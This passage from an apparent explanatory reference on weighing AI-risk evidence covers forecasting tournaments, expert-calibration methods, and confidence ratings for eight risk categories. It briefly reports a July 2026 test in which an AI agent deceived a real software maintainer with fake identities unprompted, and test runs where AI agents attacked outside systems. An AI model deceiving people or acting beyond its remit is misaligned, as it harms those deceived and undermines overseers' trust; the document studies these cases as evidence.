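They defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The figures are medians.

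| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites the tournament for a "roughly 3%" chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. That figure comes from the AI experts alone, and the superforecasters' median was about an eighth of it.

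Four months of discussion, with money offered for good arguments, barely changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence carefully. They think it makes more sense if people looked more for evidence that confirmed their views when any embarrassing result was further off. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

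The format may also have been at fault. In comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting over a week for feedback. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may not have been typical of their fields.

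A smaller Forecasting Research Institute project tried again with 22 participants chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. They expected one of the best questions to close about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point. If that estimate is right, most of this disagreement will remain after the Delphi study's forecast period ends.

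### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
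| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more, but the rest of the results don't support concluding that the experts are also right about the danger. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than a simple prediction that nothing would change.

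Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risk, which is the most important result for anyone hoping to use a track record.

The superforecasters' mistake about AI progress is still some reason to doubt their risk forecasts, because many of them expected advanced AI to arrive late. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they gave a 13% chance that by 2070 AI would be able to replace human labor cheaply or transform the economy to a similar degree. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed this would happen, while the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Even on that assumption, the superforecasters' median was a sixth of the experts', so most of the disagreement is about what advanced AI would do, which benchmark scores can't settle.

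Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes forecasts by 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something like extinction. Their median forecasts were close to the actual results on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast for the best AI was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecasters underestimated AI on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% achieved) and overestimated it on a programming test (88% forecast, 80.9% achieved).

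The forecasters were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when about 0.6% did.

Three questions in this survey come closer to the Delphi study's subject. Respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger from its models in three areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3, or 0.26. Forecasting 50% each time would have scored slightly better, at 0.25. But three questions are far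 too few to judge anyone by, and these covered a company's ratings of danger rather than actual harm.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of experts who answer new questions about AI in regular waves. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030 (Bazir, *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*) and a 60% chance by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). A year later, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Live Science.

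An event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so this alone doesn't show that the panel is poorly calibrated. But the miss was in the usual direction, underestimating AI progress. In spring 2026, the panel forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long a task takes a human expert. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

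*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts from several groups. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and AI experts less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He says he underestimated progress too.

It's reasonable to conclude that experts tend to underestimate what AI will be able to do, but not that they underestimate the harm it will cause. Whether a capability leads to catastrophe also depends on people's decisions to use it, defenses against it, and luck. None of these surveys has yet tested forecasts of large harms.

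### Matching definitions before comparing probabilities

The Delphi panel, the tournament experts and the superforecasters all estimated the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2030. The panel's 21.5% is 61 times the tournament experts' 0.35% and 2,150 times the superforecasters' 0.01%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that the definitions differ. In the Delphi study, a catastrophe meant at least one million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, while the tournament's definition required about 800 million deaths.

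How much of the gap the definitions could explain depends on how quickly catastrophes become less likely as they get bigger. Going from one million deaths to 800 million is almost three tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase made a catastrophe four times less likely, the probability would fall by a factor of about 56. The table starts from 21.5% and shows the probability that would remain at the tournament's threshold.

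| Each tenfold rise in deaths divides the probability by | Chance of 800 million deaths |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 0.38% |
| 10 | 0.03% |
| 14 | 0.01% |

If the factor is four, the definition explains nearly all of the difference from the tournament's AI experts. Matching the superforecasters' estimate would require a factor of 14. Nobody knows the right factor for AI, and it may not be constant, so this calculation shows only that the figures might be compatible.

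Other differences between the studies make their estimates easier to reconcile. Some of the 21.5% must come from panelists who were thinking about money or democracy, so the chance of a million deaths should be lower. If it were half as high, a factor of just over three would be enough to match the tournament experts. The Delphi figures are also means, while the tournament's are medians, and a few very high answers raise a mean much more than a median. An assessor could remove this difference by calculating medians from the Delphi study's public data.

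The definition can't explain the gap between experts and superforecasters in the tournament. Both groups answered the same question with the same threshold, but their medians for 2030 still differed by a factor of 35.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also describes its results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". It cites a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. The financial threshold is close to the Delphi study's, but the threshold for deaths is a thousand times lower. If the panelists' 21.5% were close to the probability of 1,000 deaths, that would be a reason to suspect that their figure is too high.

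People can misread a probability because they misunderstand the question behind it. After the Forecasting Research Institute launched its standing panel, readers noticed an error in how it had reported a question that involved predicting other panelists' judgments. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that it revised the report. Before comparing two probabilities, an assessor should find the exact wording of both questions, the dates they cover, and whether each figure is a mean or a median.

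### Weighting experts by their record

The Delphi study gave equal weight to every panelist who rated a risk. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed an alternative, the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Analysts have used it for subjects such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear safety, where data are scarce and mistakes can have serious consequences.

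The test consists of seed questions, usually ten or more, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn but the experts don't know. For each question, an expert gives a low, middle and high value. The true answer should have a 5% chance of falling below the low value, a 50% chance of falling below the middle value, and a 95% chance of falling below the high value. The first row below shows the pattern expected from a perfectly calibrated expert over 20 questions.

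| | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert A | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Expert B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss the ideal pattern by at least this much through bad luck:

Score = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ s ln(s/p))

N is the number of questions, s is the share of answers that fell in each column, p is the ideal share (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%), and χ² has three degrees of freedom. Expert B was overconfident, because half of the true answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them.

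Analysts then multiply each expert's calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. This stops experts from doing well by giving ranges so wide that they can't be wrong. Experts below a minimum calibration score get no weight. Expert B would probably fall below it, regardless of how many papers B had published.

Weighting experts by their performance has a good but not spectacular record. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke tested Cooke's own method on 33 studies. They used some of the seed questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to test those weights. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure combining calibration and information. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, since equal weighting was somewhat better calibrated on the questions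 held back.

The main difficulty in using the model for AI is finding seed questions that test the right skill. Questions about AI benchmarks are easy to write and quick to resolve. In the tournament, they would have given more weight to the experts, while questions about hydrogen prices would have given more to the superforecasters. Neither set would have shown who was right about catastrophes, because short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk.

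Seed questions about harm would be closer to the forecasts being judged. An organizer could ask how much money banks in a certain country will report losing to voice-cloning fraud next year, or how many people a hospital regulator will record as injured after following a chatbot's advice. Such questions would suit fraud and false information fairly well, but they would help much less with AI systems pursuing their own goals, where there are few past harms to count. Covering each of the Delphi study's 24 risks with ten seed questions would also require 240 questions, though each panelist would need to answer only those in their own fields.

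AI systems could provide a cheap second opinion. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots, but the margin was not statistically significant. Alexander adds that researchers don't yet know how this success declines on less traditional questions. A good record on traditional questions therefore may not carry over to estimating the probability of a catastrophe by 2030, whether the forecaster is an AI system or a human superforecaster.

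### Whether a rough number is better than none

Some people would keep probabilities like these out of policy altogether, because the forecasters have no track record on comparable events and small changes in a question can greatly change the answers. When the tournament's organizers surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in ...") gave estimates of extinction risk six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages, according to a comment on the tournament's announcement. One of the institute's employees replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible, but nobody in that discussion could say by how much. Estimates that depend this heavily on the answer format may reflect the questionnaire more than the risk from AI.

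A figure also tends to lose its caveats once it leaves the paper it came from, as happened with the Delphi study's results.

One argument for using experts' probabilities is that regulators have to make decisions despite uncertainty. A regulator who refuses to require a safety test because the danger is "too uncertain" is treating the chance of harm as low enough to ignore, without giving an estimate that others can dispute. Numerical forecasts are also easier to check than verbal ones. It is clear that superforecasters misjudged AI's progress in mathematics because they gave a probability of 2.3%, whereas they could still defend a forecast of "unlikely". Combining numerical forecasts can also improve accuracy. In the tournament, the group's median was more accurate than a typical participant by about one standard deviation.

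The second view is more persuasive as a reason to collect probabilities, but the first is more persuasive as a warning against basing a rule on them. Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of a $100 billion loss by a tenth. If the measure costs $20 million, it pays for itself as long as the chance was above 0.2% to begin with, so a regulator could approve it without knowing whether the true figure is 2% or 20%. If it costs $1 billion, the chance has to be above 10%, and the panel's estimates aren't reliable enough to show whether most risks are above or below that level.

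For incident data, Mengesha and colleagues proposed giving no figure when plausible estimates differ by a factor of more than 100. That rule is also a reasonable check on experts' probabilities. The tournament's two medians for an AI catastrophe by 2100 differ by a factor of six, so an assessor could report them as a range. The medians for extinction by 2030 differ by a factor of 200, so the assessor should report the disagreement instead.

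Sometimes the disagreement matters less than it seems. The tournament's organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different catastrophes. Experts and superforecasters both gave the largest share to AI.

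## Combining the ratings and applying them to eight risks

After rating the level of concern about a finding's methods, coherence, adequacy and relevance, an assessor must combine the four ratings into one level of confidence. Lewin and colleagues give no formula for this, but their guidance narrows the choice considerably.

### From four concerns to one level

Every finding starts at high confidence. A serious concern about any component normally lowers the rating by one or two levels. A single minor or moderate concern may not lower it, but two or more together can lower it by one level. The four components count equally, but only because nobody has shown that any matters more.

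Lewin and colleagues took these worked examples from two health reviews. "None" means no concerns or very minor ones.

| Finding | Methods | Coherence | Adequacy | Relevance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women across the world reported that health workers used physical force on them during childbirth (15 studies) | Moderate | None | None | Minor | High |
| Lay health workers had trouble staying safe in dangerous places or at night (5 studies) | Moderate | Minor | Moderate | Minor | Moderate |
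| Some unsalaried lay health workers strongly wanted regular pay (2 studies) | Minor | Minor | Serious | Moderate | Low |
| Women in Tanzania and Brazil reported bed restraints and mouth gags during childbirth (2 studies) | Moderate | Minor | Serious | Moderate | Very low |

Lewin and colleagues advise against turning these ratings into a score because it makes judgments look more precise than they are. If a minor concern counted as one point, a moderate one as two and a serious one as three, the four findings would score 3, 6, 7 and 8. Going from 3 to 6 lowers confidence by one level, but so does going from 7 to 8. A finding could also score 3 because of one serious concern, which would normally rule out high confidence, yet the finding about physical force scored 3 and kept its high rating.

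How much a concern matters also depends on the finding. Lewin and colleagues suggest that concerns about coherence and adequacy may be particularly important when a finding proposes a theory, because a theory needs plenty of data that clearly fit it.

Someone who uses the rating later can also count the same weakness twice. If the editor in Brazil finds a claim rated low, she may want to lower the rating further because all the sources are from the United States and Europe. She should first read the reason for the rating, since the assessor may already have lowered it because of this.

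One purpose of the written reason is to let a colleague disagree with the rating. It can be a single sentence, as long as it names the concerns that changed the rating. For example, a colleague could dispute "Low, because the paper argues for this and cites no measurements," but "Low, due to limited evidence" is too vague to dispute.

### When two raters disagree

The findings about pay and restraints each rest on two studies with thin data, and they differ only in whether the concerns about methods are minor or moderate. Yet one was rated low confidence and the other very low. The ratings come from different reviews, and either team could plausibly have given both findings the same level.

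Lewin and colleagues expect assessors to differ but don't ask them to rate findings separately before discussing them. In *Barriers and facilitators of access to maternity care for African-born women*, a review of research in Australia, two reviewers did rate the findings independently and then agreed on a final level. The protocol for *Family and informal caregivers’ acceptance, concerns and expectations*, a planned review of carers' views on AI in dementia care, adds a third reviewer for disagreements that discussion can't settle. Separate rating is worth the extra time because someone who hears a colleague's rating first may move toward it, and then neither of them learns that they disagreed.

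Suppose Maria and Tom each rate this finding using only the MIT repository: "The cost of building advanced AI is concentrating power in a few companies and governments." Both find an argument but no measurements, so they record serious concerns about methods and lower their ratings two levels, from high to low. Maria stops there, but Tom also records serious concerns about adequacy and lowers his rating to very low.

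When Tom and Maria compare notes, they see that he made the second reduction because there was "no data on market shares". He had already lowered the rating for missing measurements, so he has counted the same weakness twice. Under adequacy, he should have asked whether the authors explain their reasoning in enough detail. He and Maria agree that the argument is brief but has no missing steps. Tom changes his concern to moderate, and they settle on a rating of low.

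If Tom had instead written that the authors skip a step in the argument, he would have identified a separate weakness, and a rating of very low would have been reasonable. Maria and Tom should record their first ratings as well as the final one. If two careful people first rated a finding one level apart, it is close to a boundary, and readers may want to know that.

### Eight findings from the repository

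The ratings below are this reference's own and only illustrative, and no expert panel has reviewed them. They rely on the summaries and tables that Slattery and colleagues published for the March 2025 version, so an assessor who read all the source frameworks could well change some of them. Lewin and colleagues also intend the method for well-conducted syntheses of research, but the repository sorts claims without weighing their evidence.

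In the first table, "Documents" is the number of documents in the whole subdomain after merging the five known families. "Cited" is the number of separate sources that Slattery and colleagues cite for the particular claim in their summary of the subdomain. The number of independent sources is probably between the two, because other documents may make the same claim and some cited sources may share an origin.

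| Subdomain | Finding | Documents | Cited | Evidence stage in the catalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | AI systems in public use have treated or portrayed people worse because of their race, sex or another group trait | 36 | 4 | Observed, according to one team |
| False information | People have come to harm after acting on false information that an AI system gave them by accident | 20 | 5 or 6 | Observed, according to one team |
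| Loss of privacy | Language models have revealed private information from their training data | 34 | 5 | Observed, according to one team |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | AI has enabled people with little technical training to carry out cyberattacks | 31 | 2 | Argued |
| AI pursuing its own goals | An AI agent has deceived real people, without instructions to do so, in order to complete a task | 28 | 9 | Argued |
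| Power centralization | The cost of building advanced AI is concentrating power in a few companies and governments | 22 | 5 | Argued |
| Multi-agent risks | AI systems that share a goal can still get in each other's way | 3 | 1 | Shown in a test |
| AI welfare | Some AI systems in use today can suffer | 2 | 0 | Argued, but only for future systems |

The first three rows refer to Weidinger's team, whose 2022 paper labels discrimination, harm from false information, and leaks of private information as "observed", and help with writing code for cyberattacks as "anticipated". A label isn't a documented case, so an assessor would still need to find the cases behind it.

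The count for false information is "5 or 6" because two of the sources come from Tsinghua University and may share authors.

The privacy row shows why citations should be checked. Slattery and colleagues cite two sources for the example of Samsung employees who accidentally leaked confidential material to OpenAI by using ChatGPT for coding. One is Weidinger's 2021 paper, which came out before ChatGPT existed, so only the other can describe the case. The example also supports a different finding, since the employees gave the information to a company and no model revealed it from its training data.

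The next table rates only the catalog's support. All eight findings start at high. A claim about the world that rests only on argument loses two levels under methods, which has the same effect as starting it at low.

| Subdomain | Methods | Coherence | Adequacy | Relevance | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | Moderate | Minor | None | Minor | Moderate | Many authors agree, but most of them classify risks and do not document cases |
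| False information | Serious | Minor | Moderate | Minor | Low | The authors cover false answers in more depth than what people did because of them |
| Loss of privacy | Moderate | Minor | Moderate | Minor | Moderate | The claim is simple, but all five sources are surveys or classifications |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Serious | Minor | Serious | Moderate | Very low | Two teams argue briefly that this could happen, and the summary contains no such attack |
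| AI pursuing its own goals | Serious | Minor | Moderate | Serious | Very low | The authors describe what a more advanced system might do, not what one has done |
| Power centralization | Serious | Minor | Moderate | Minor | Low | The authors give a clear argument, and the summary contains no measurements |
| Multi-agent risks | Moderate | None | None | Moderate | Moderate | One detailed experiment can support "can", but it used driving models and needs repeating |
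| AI welfare | Serious | Too few sources to test | Serious | Serious | Very low | Nobody cited claims this about present systems, and researchers have no accepted test for it |

Three findings are rated moderate for quite different reasons. For example, dozens of documents support the finding about discrimination, but most of them provide little evidence, while the finding about multi-agent risks is supported by a single experiment with driving models. More taxonomies would do little for either rating. A few well-documented cases would help the discrimination rating, and repeating the experiment would help the multi-agent rating.

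### Adding evidence from outside the catalog

Most of the added evidence comes from the 869 incidents that Rao and colleagues sorted into the repository's categories. They had GPT-4o classify each incident three times and kept a category only if it came up at least twice. The rest comes from the 2026 tests in which AI agents acted against real people and outside systems. These ratings don't include a new search for evidence on each subject, so good evidence may exist elsewhere for a risk that the table rates low.

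| Subdomain | Added evidence | Catalog alone | With added evidence | What would change the new rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | About 235 incidents of discrimination or toxic content | Moderate | High | Proof that the documented cases were misreported |
| False information | About 113 incidents of misinformation | Low | Moderate | A court or medical record that traces an injury or loss to a false answer |
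| Loss of privacy | About 61 incidents of compromised privacy | Moderate | Moderate | A test in which researchers recover real people's data from a released model |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Intrusions by AI agents during tests | Very low | Low | Criminal cases, or an experiment that compares untrained people with and without AI |
| AI pursuing its own goals | The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident | Very low | High | Evidence that a person told the agent to deceive |
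| Power centralization | None | Low | Low | Several years of figures on market shares and computing power |
| Multi-agent risks | None | Moderate | Moderate | A repeat of the experiment with other kinds of AI system |
| AI welfare | None | Very low | Very low | An accepted way to tell whether a system feels anything |

**AI pursuing its own goals.** This rating changes the most. Slattery and colleagues cite nine sources on deception by AI systems with their own goals, but together these support only a very low rating, because arguments about future systems can't show that such deception has already happened. One incident does show it. In a July 2026 test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities on a real software maintainer without being told to. Whether the model thought the maintainer was simulated matters for judging its motives, but not for deciding whether it practiced deception.

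In Rao and colleagues' comparison, AI systems pursuing their own goals accounted for less than 1% of incidents up to January 2025, or at most eight cases, so there was little sign in the incident database that this risk was pressing.

**Discrimination and false information.** Both ratings rise by one level. Among other incidents, Rao and colleagues describe a Google image search for "CEO" in which the first woman to appear was a Barbie doll, after 11 rows of men. This isn't among the worst harms in the catalog, but it clearly shows a system in public use portraying women worse than men, and the finding is no broader than that.

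False information isn't rated high because some of the 113 incidents may involve false claims that nobody acted on, and GPT-4o may have classified too many incidents as misinformation. One properly checked case would settle whether the rating should be high.

**Privacy.** The finding is about language models revealing their training data, but the subdomain, with about 61 incidents, also covers systems that collect or infer private information. An assessor could read the reports in an afternoon and raise the rating to high if they found one clear example of a model revealing its training data.

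**Cyberattacks.** The added evidence is indirect, because professional testers set up the runs in which Claude models attacked outside systems. The runs don't show that an untrained person has used AI this way, but they make it more plausible, since an agent that needs little direction from an expert may need little from a beginner. AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned for hacking would be a good place to look next.

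Slattery and colleagues do give a more dramatic example in this subdomain, of a small pharmaceutical company that used generative AI in 2022 to develop 40,000 chemical nerve agents in under six hours. Their source for it isn't one of the 65 frameworks. The example also belongs with a separate finding about designing weapons, and even there, designing a chemical on a computer falls far short of making and using it.

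### High confidence that a harm exists, very low confidence in its size

The finding about discrimination got a high rating because it is only that the harm has happened. If the editor's company uses AI to screen job applicants, she may want a more useful entry in her risk register, such as "AI hiring tools reject qualified women at least five percentage points more often than equally qualified men."

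This is a claim about size, so it needs a GRADE rating, which starts at low because incident reports are observational. It falls to very low because nobody knows how many decisions these tools made or what share of the unfair ones reached the database. The 235 incidents would represent 235,000 unfair decisions if one in a thousand reached the database, and 235 million if one in a million did. Those estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, which is too much to give any figure under Mengesha and colleagues' rule. Many of the incidents are also unrelated to hiring.

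So the same 235 incidents support high confidence in one claim about discrimination and very low confidence in another. The very low rating is no reason to think the effect is small.

Better evidence on the size of the effect wouldn't be hard to get. Researchers could send hiring tools thousands of applications that are identical except for a man's or a woman's name, assigned at random. Under GRADE, the evidence would start at high certainty. The result would apply only to the tools tested, so the editor would want to know whether hers was one of them.

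The ratings for existence and size differ just as much for the risk of AI systems pursuing their own goals. If the finding had been "AI agents often deceive people in ordinary use", its rating would have stayed at very low despite the July incident.

### Which risks are thin, repeated or speculative

The ratings can't be used to rank the subdomains, because each rating depends on which finding was chosen. One case is enough to show that "an AI agent has deceived real people", but showing that "the cost of building advanced AI is concentrating power" takes evidence of a trend and its cause. If the power finding had been "at least one government has used AI to censor its critics", a single documented case could have earned it a high rating too. The tables are more useful for showing what kind of support each finding has.

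AI welfare and multi-agent risks are thinly sourced, with two and three documents respectively. The cyberattack finding is arguably more thinly sourced than the multi-agent one, even though its subdomain has 31 documents, because Slattery and colleagues cite only the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Gabriel's team for the idea that AI could let people with limited technical experience produce malware. Most of the other documents in the subdomain are about something else, such as faster attacks by skilled hackers, autonomous weapons or new pathogens.

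**Repetition.** Merging the known families removes between 7% and 15% of the documents in the six larger subdomains:

| Subdomain | Documents before merging | After merging | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralization | 26 | 22 | 15% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 36 | 31 | 14% |
| False information | 23 | 20 | 13% |
| Unfair discrimination | 40 | 36 | 10% |
| Loss of privacy | 37 | 34 | 8% |
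| AI pursuing its own goals | 30 | 28 | 7% |

Merging families removes fewer documents than a skeptic might expect, and far fewer than checking which ones make the particular claim. Repetition could still be much more common, because merging catches only repeats by the same team. Two of the nine sources on deception, by Hagendorff and Ji, survey other people's work, and nobody has traced where their claims about it came from.

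Of the eight risks, power centralization is the most likely to be a widely shared claim that comes from only a few sources. Slattery and colleagues cite four sources for the premise that advanced AI takes a great deal of computing power, expertise, money and data, and two for the conclusion that a handful of companies or governments could therefore monopolize it. Only one, a 2021 paper that Hogenhout wrote at the United Nations, is cited for both. The other four may well make the whole argument too, but an assessor should check before counting five independent sources.

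Even with the outside evidence, the findings on power centralization and AI welfare are still at the argued stage, so both are speculative. Anyone with a few years of data on revenue and computing power could start testing the claim about power now, and economists may already have done so, but nobody can yet test whether an AI system suffers. The cyberattack finding is slightly beyond speculation, but only on indirect evidence.

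**The catalog omits good evidence for some risks.** The clearest example is AI systems pursuing their own goals, a risk whose rating rose from very low to high because of one incident that happened after the compilers had finished their list. A company that relied only on the catalog's support would have treated this finding as guesswork.

The two incident-based frameworks that the MIT AI Risk Initiative added to the catalog in December 2025 might contain enough documented cases to support the higher ratings for discrimination, false information and privacy without outside evidence. Another addition, a research agenda by Anwar and colleagues, would strengthen the multi-agent finding if it reports its own experiments.

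None of the nine additions is described as covering AI welfare, and the selection rules exclude specialist papers on it. The catalog does cite outside work suggesting that some philosophers and consciousness researchers think sentient AI is possible in theory. The claim "some specialists think AI systems could one day be sentient" would therefore get a much higher rating than "some AI systems in use today can suffer". The second claim's rating of very low is provisional because it reflects how little this catalog contains on the subject, and an assessor should search the specialist literature before using it.

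## Using confidence ratings to set priorities

Once each risk in her register has a confidence rating, the editor still has to decide which ones get money and staff. She can easily go wrong in two ways.

Dropping every risk with a low rating would have removed the finding about AI agents deceiving people. A single incident later raised that finding's rating from very low to high. A clean record can mislead people too. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, recall that the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth launch.

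A funder could also rank risks by how often catalogs mention them. In the March 2025 version of the MIT repository, three times as many documents mention unfair discrimination as mention competitive dynamics. Dividing money in proportion to mentions would give discrimination three times as much, even though the Delphi panel's five most severe risks include competitive dynamics but not discrimination.

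### Why severity times confidence gives the wrong answer

Someone might rank risks by scoring severity from 1 to 5 and confidence from 1 to 4, then multiplying the two. A catastrophe with very low confidence would score 5 × 1 = 5 and a well-documented nuisance 2 × 4 = 8, so the nuisance would rank higher.

If researchers then established beyond much doubt that the catastrophe was extremely unlikely, confidence would rise to 4 and the score would quadruple to 20. The catastrophe would become a higher priority because of evidence that should make it a lower one.

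Confidence that the harm will happen is a probability, so it would belong in the score's multiplication, but GRADE-CERQual doesn't supply it. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the international risk management standard ISO 31000 advises ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood.

Confidence ratings help readers decide how wide a range of probabilities to take seriously. The range might be 4% to 6% for a well-studied risk and 0.1% to 20% for a poorly understood one. If the two ends of the wider range were equally likely to be right, the average would be about 10%, twice that of the well-studied risk. A low confidence rating is therefore a reason to widen the range in both directions, and the poorly understood risk can end up deserving more attention.

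### A decision grid

The grid below lists a suggested response for each combination of severity and confidence. Nobody has tested it, and the boundaries between rows are a matter of judgment.

| Worst plausible outcome | High or moderate confidence that the harm is real | Low or very low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor and easy to put right | Monitor, and fix it if the fix costs less than the harm | Note it and look again at the next review |
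| Serious but recoverable | Mitigate, starting where each dollar prevents the most harm | Investigate, if the answer could change the decision |
| Catastrophic or irreversible | Mitigate now, even at high cost | Take cheap, reversible precautions now and investigate at the same time |

The middle column is for well-supported findings that a harm happens or could happen soon. If strong evidence instead shows that a severe harm is very unlikely, as with crashes of scheduled flights, the appropriate response is to monitor it and keep the safeguards that made it unlikely.

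AI companies have already acted as the bottom right cell suggests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests hadn't shown that a novice would succeed, but the possible harm was enormous, and a company can loosen a safeguard later if better tests are reassuring.

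The editor's filter bubble claim probably belongs in the middle row, so she would investigate it, for instance by comparing readers who get personalized AI-written news with readers who don't. If she thought the damage to political life could be permanent, she would move the claim down a row. She might then limit personalization to sports and weather during the comparison, a minor change that is easy to undo.

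The bottom right cell is open to abuse, because anyone can describe a catastrophe and demand a precaution against it. A hundred such precautions at $50,000 each would cost $5 million. Two rules limit the cost. The first is to admit only risks whose sources explain every step from the AI system to the harm, which is the test already used for adequacy. The second is to prefer precautions that work against many risks, such as incident reporting or a tested procedure for shutting a system down. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly recommends that decisions about advanced AI favor investments that are useful across scenarios.

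### Cost and tractability

The grid doesn't settle which mitigation to buy first. A large risk can be a poor place to spend money if nothing much can be done about it:

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $200 million loss | 12% | 3% |
| Cost of the available measure | $30 million | $1 million |
| Share of the risk it removes | A quarter | Half |
| Average loss prevented | $6 million | $3 million |
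| Net result | $24 million worse off | $2 million better off |

Even if risk A is four times as likely as risk B, the measure against B may be the only one worth buying. The Delphi study measured neither the cost of mitigations nor how far available measures could reduce each risk. Its researchers acknowledge that decision-makers might prefer to work on risks that are both severe and fixable. They add that a catastrophic risk nobody can mitigate might call for other responses, such as restricting deployment, a moratorium on developing the most advanced AI, or helping society adapt.

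The gap between the study's two scenarios is not a reliable measure of tractability. The researchers warn that they can't separate perceived tractability from the greater room that higher figures have to fall. With pragmatic mitigations, the panelists' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%, a drop of more than half, compared with about 40% for dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, and power centralization. The panelists may have thought competition was easier to restrain, but comparing proportions only partly corrects for differences in the starting figures.

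Evidence about remedies is often as weak as evidence about risks. Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence that current risk management practices work in the real world, partly because developers and users of AI report so few incidents. An assessor should therefore rate confidence that a measure reduces a harm separately from confidence that the harm is real. The editor could be confident that chatbots give readers false answers and still not know whether a warning label helps.

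### When to study a risk before paying to reduce it

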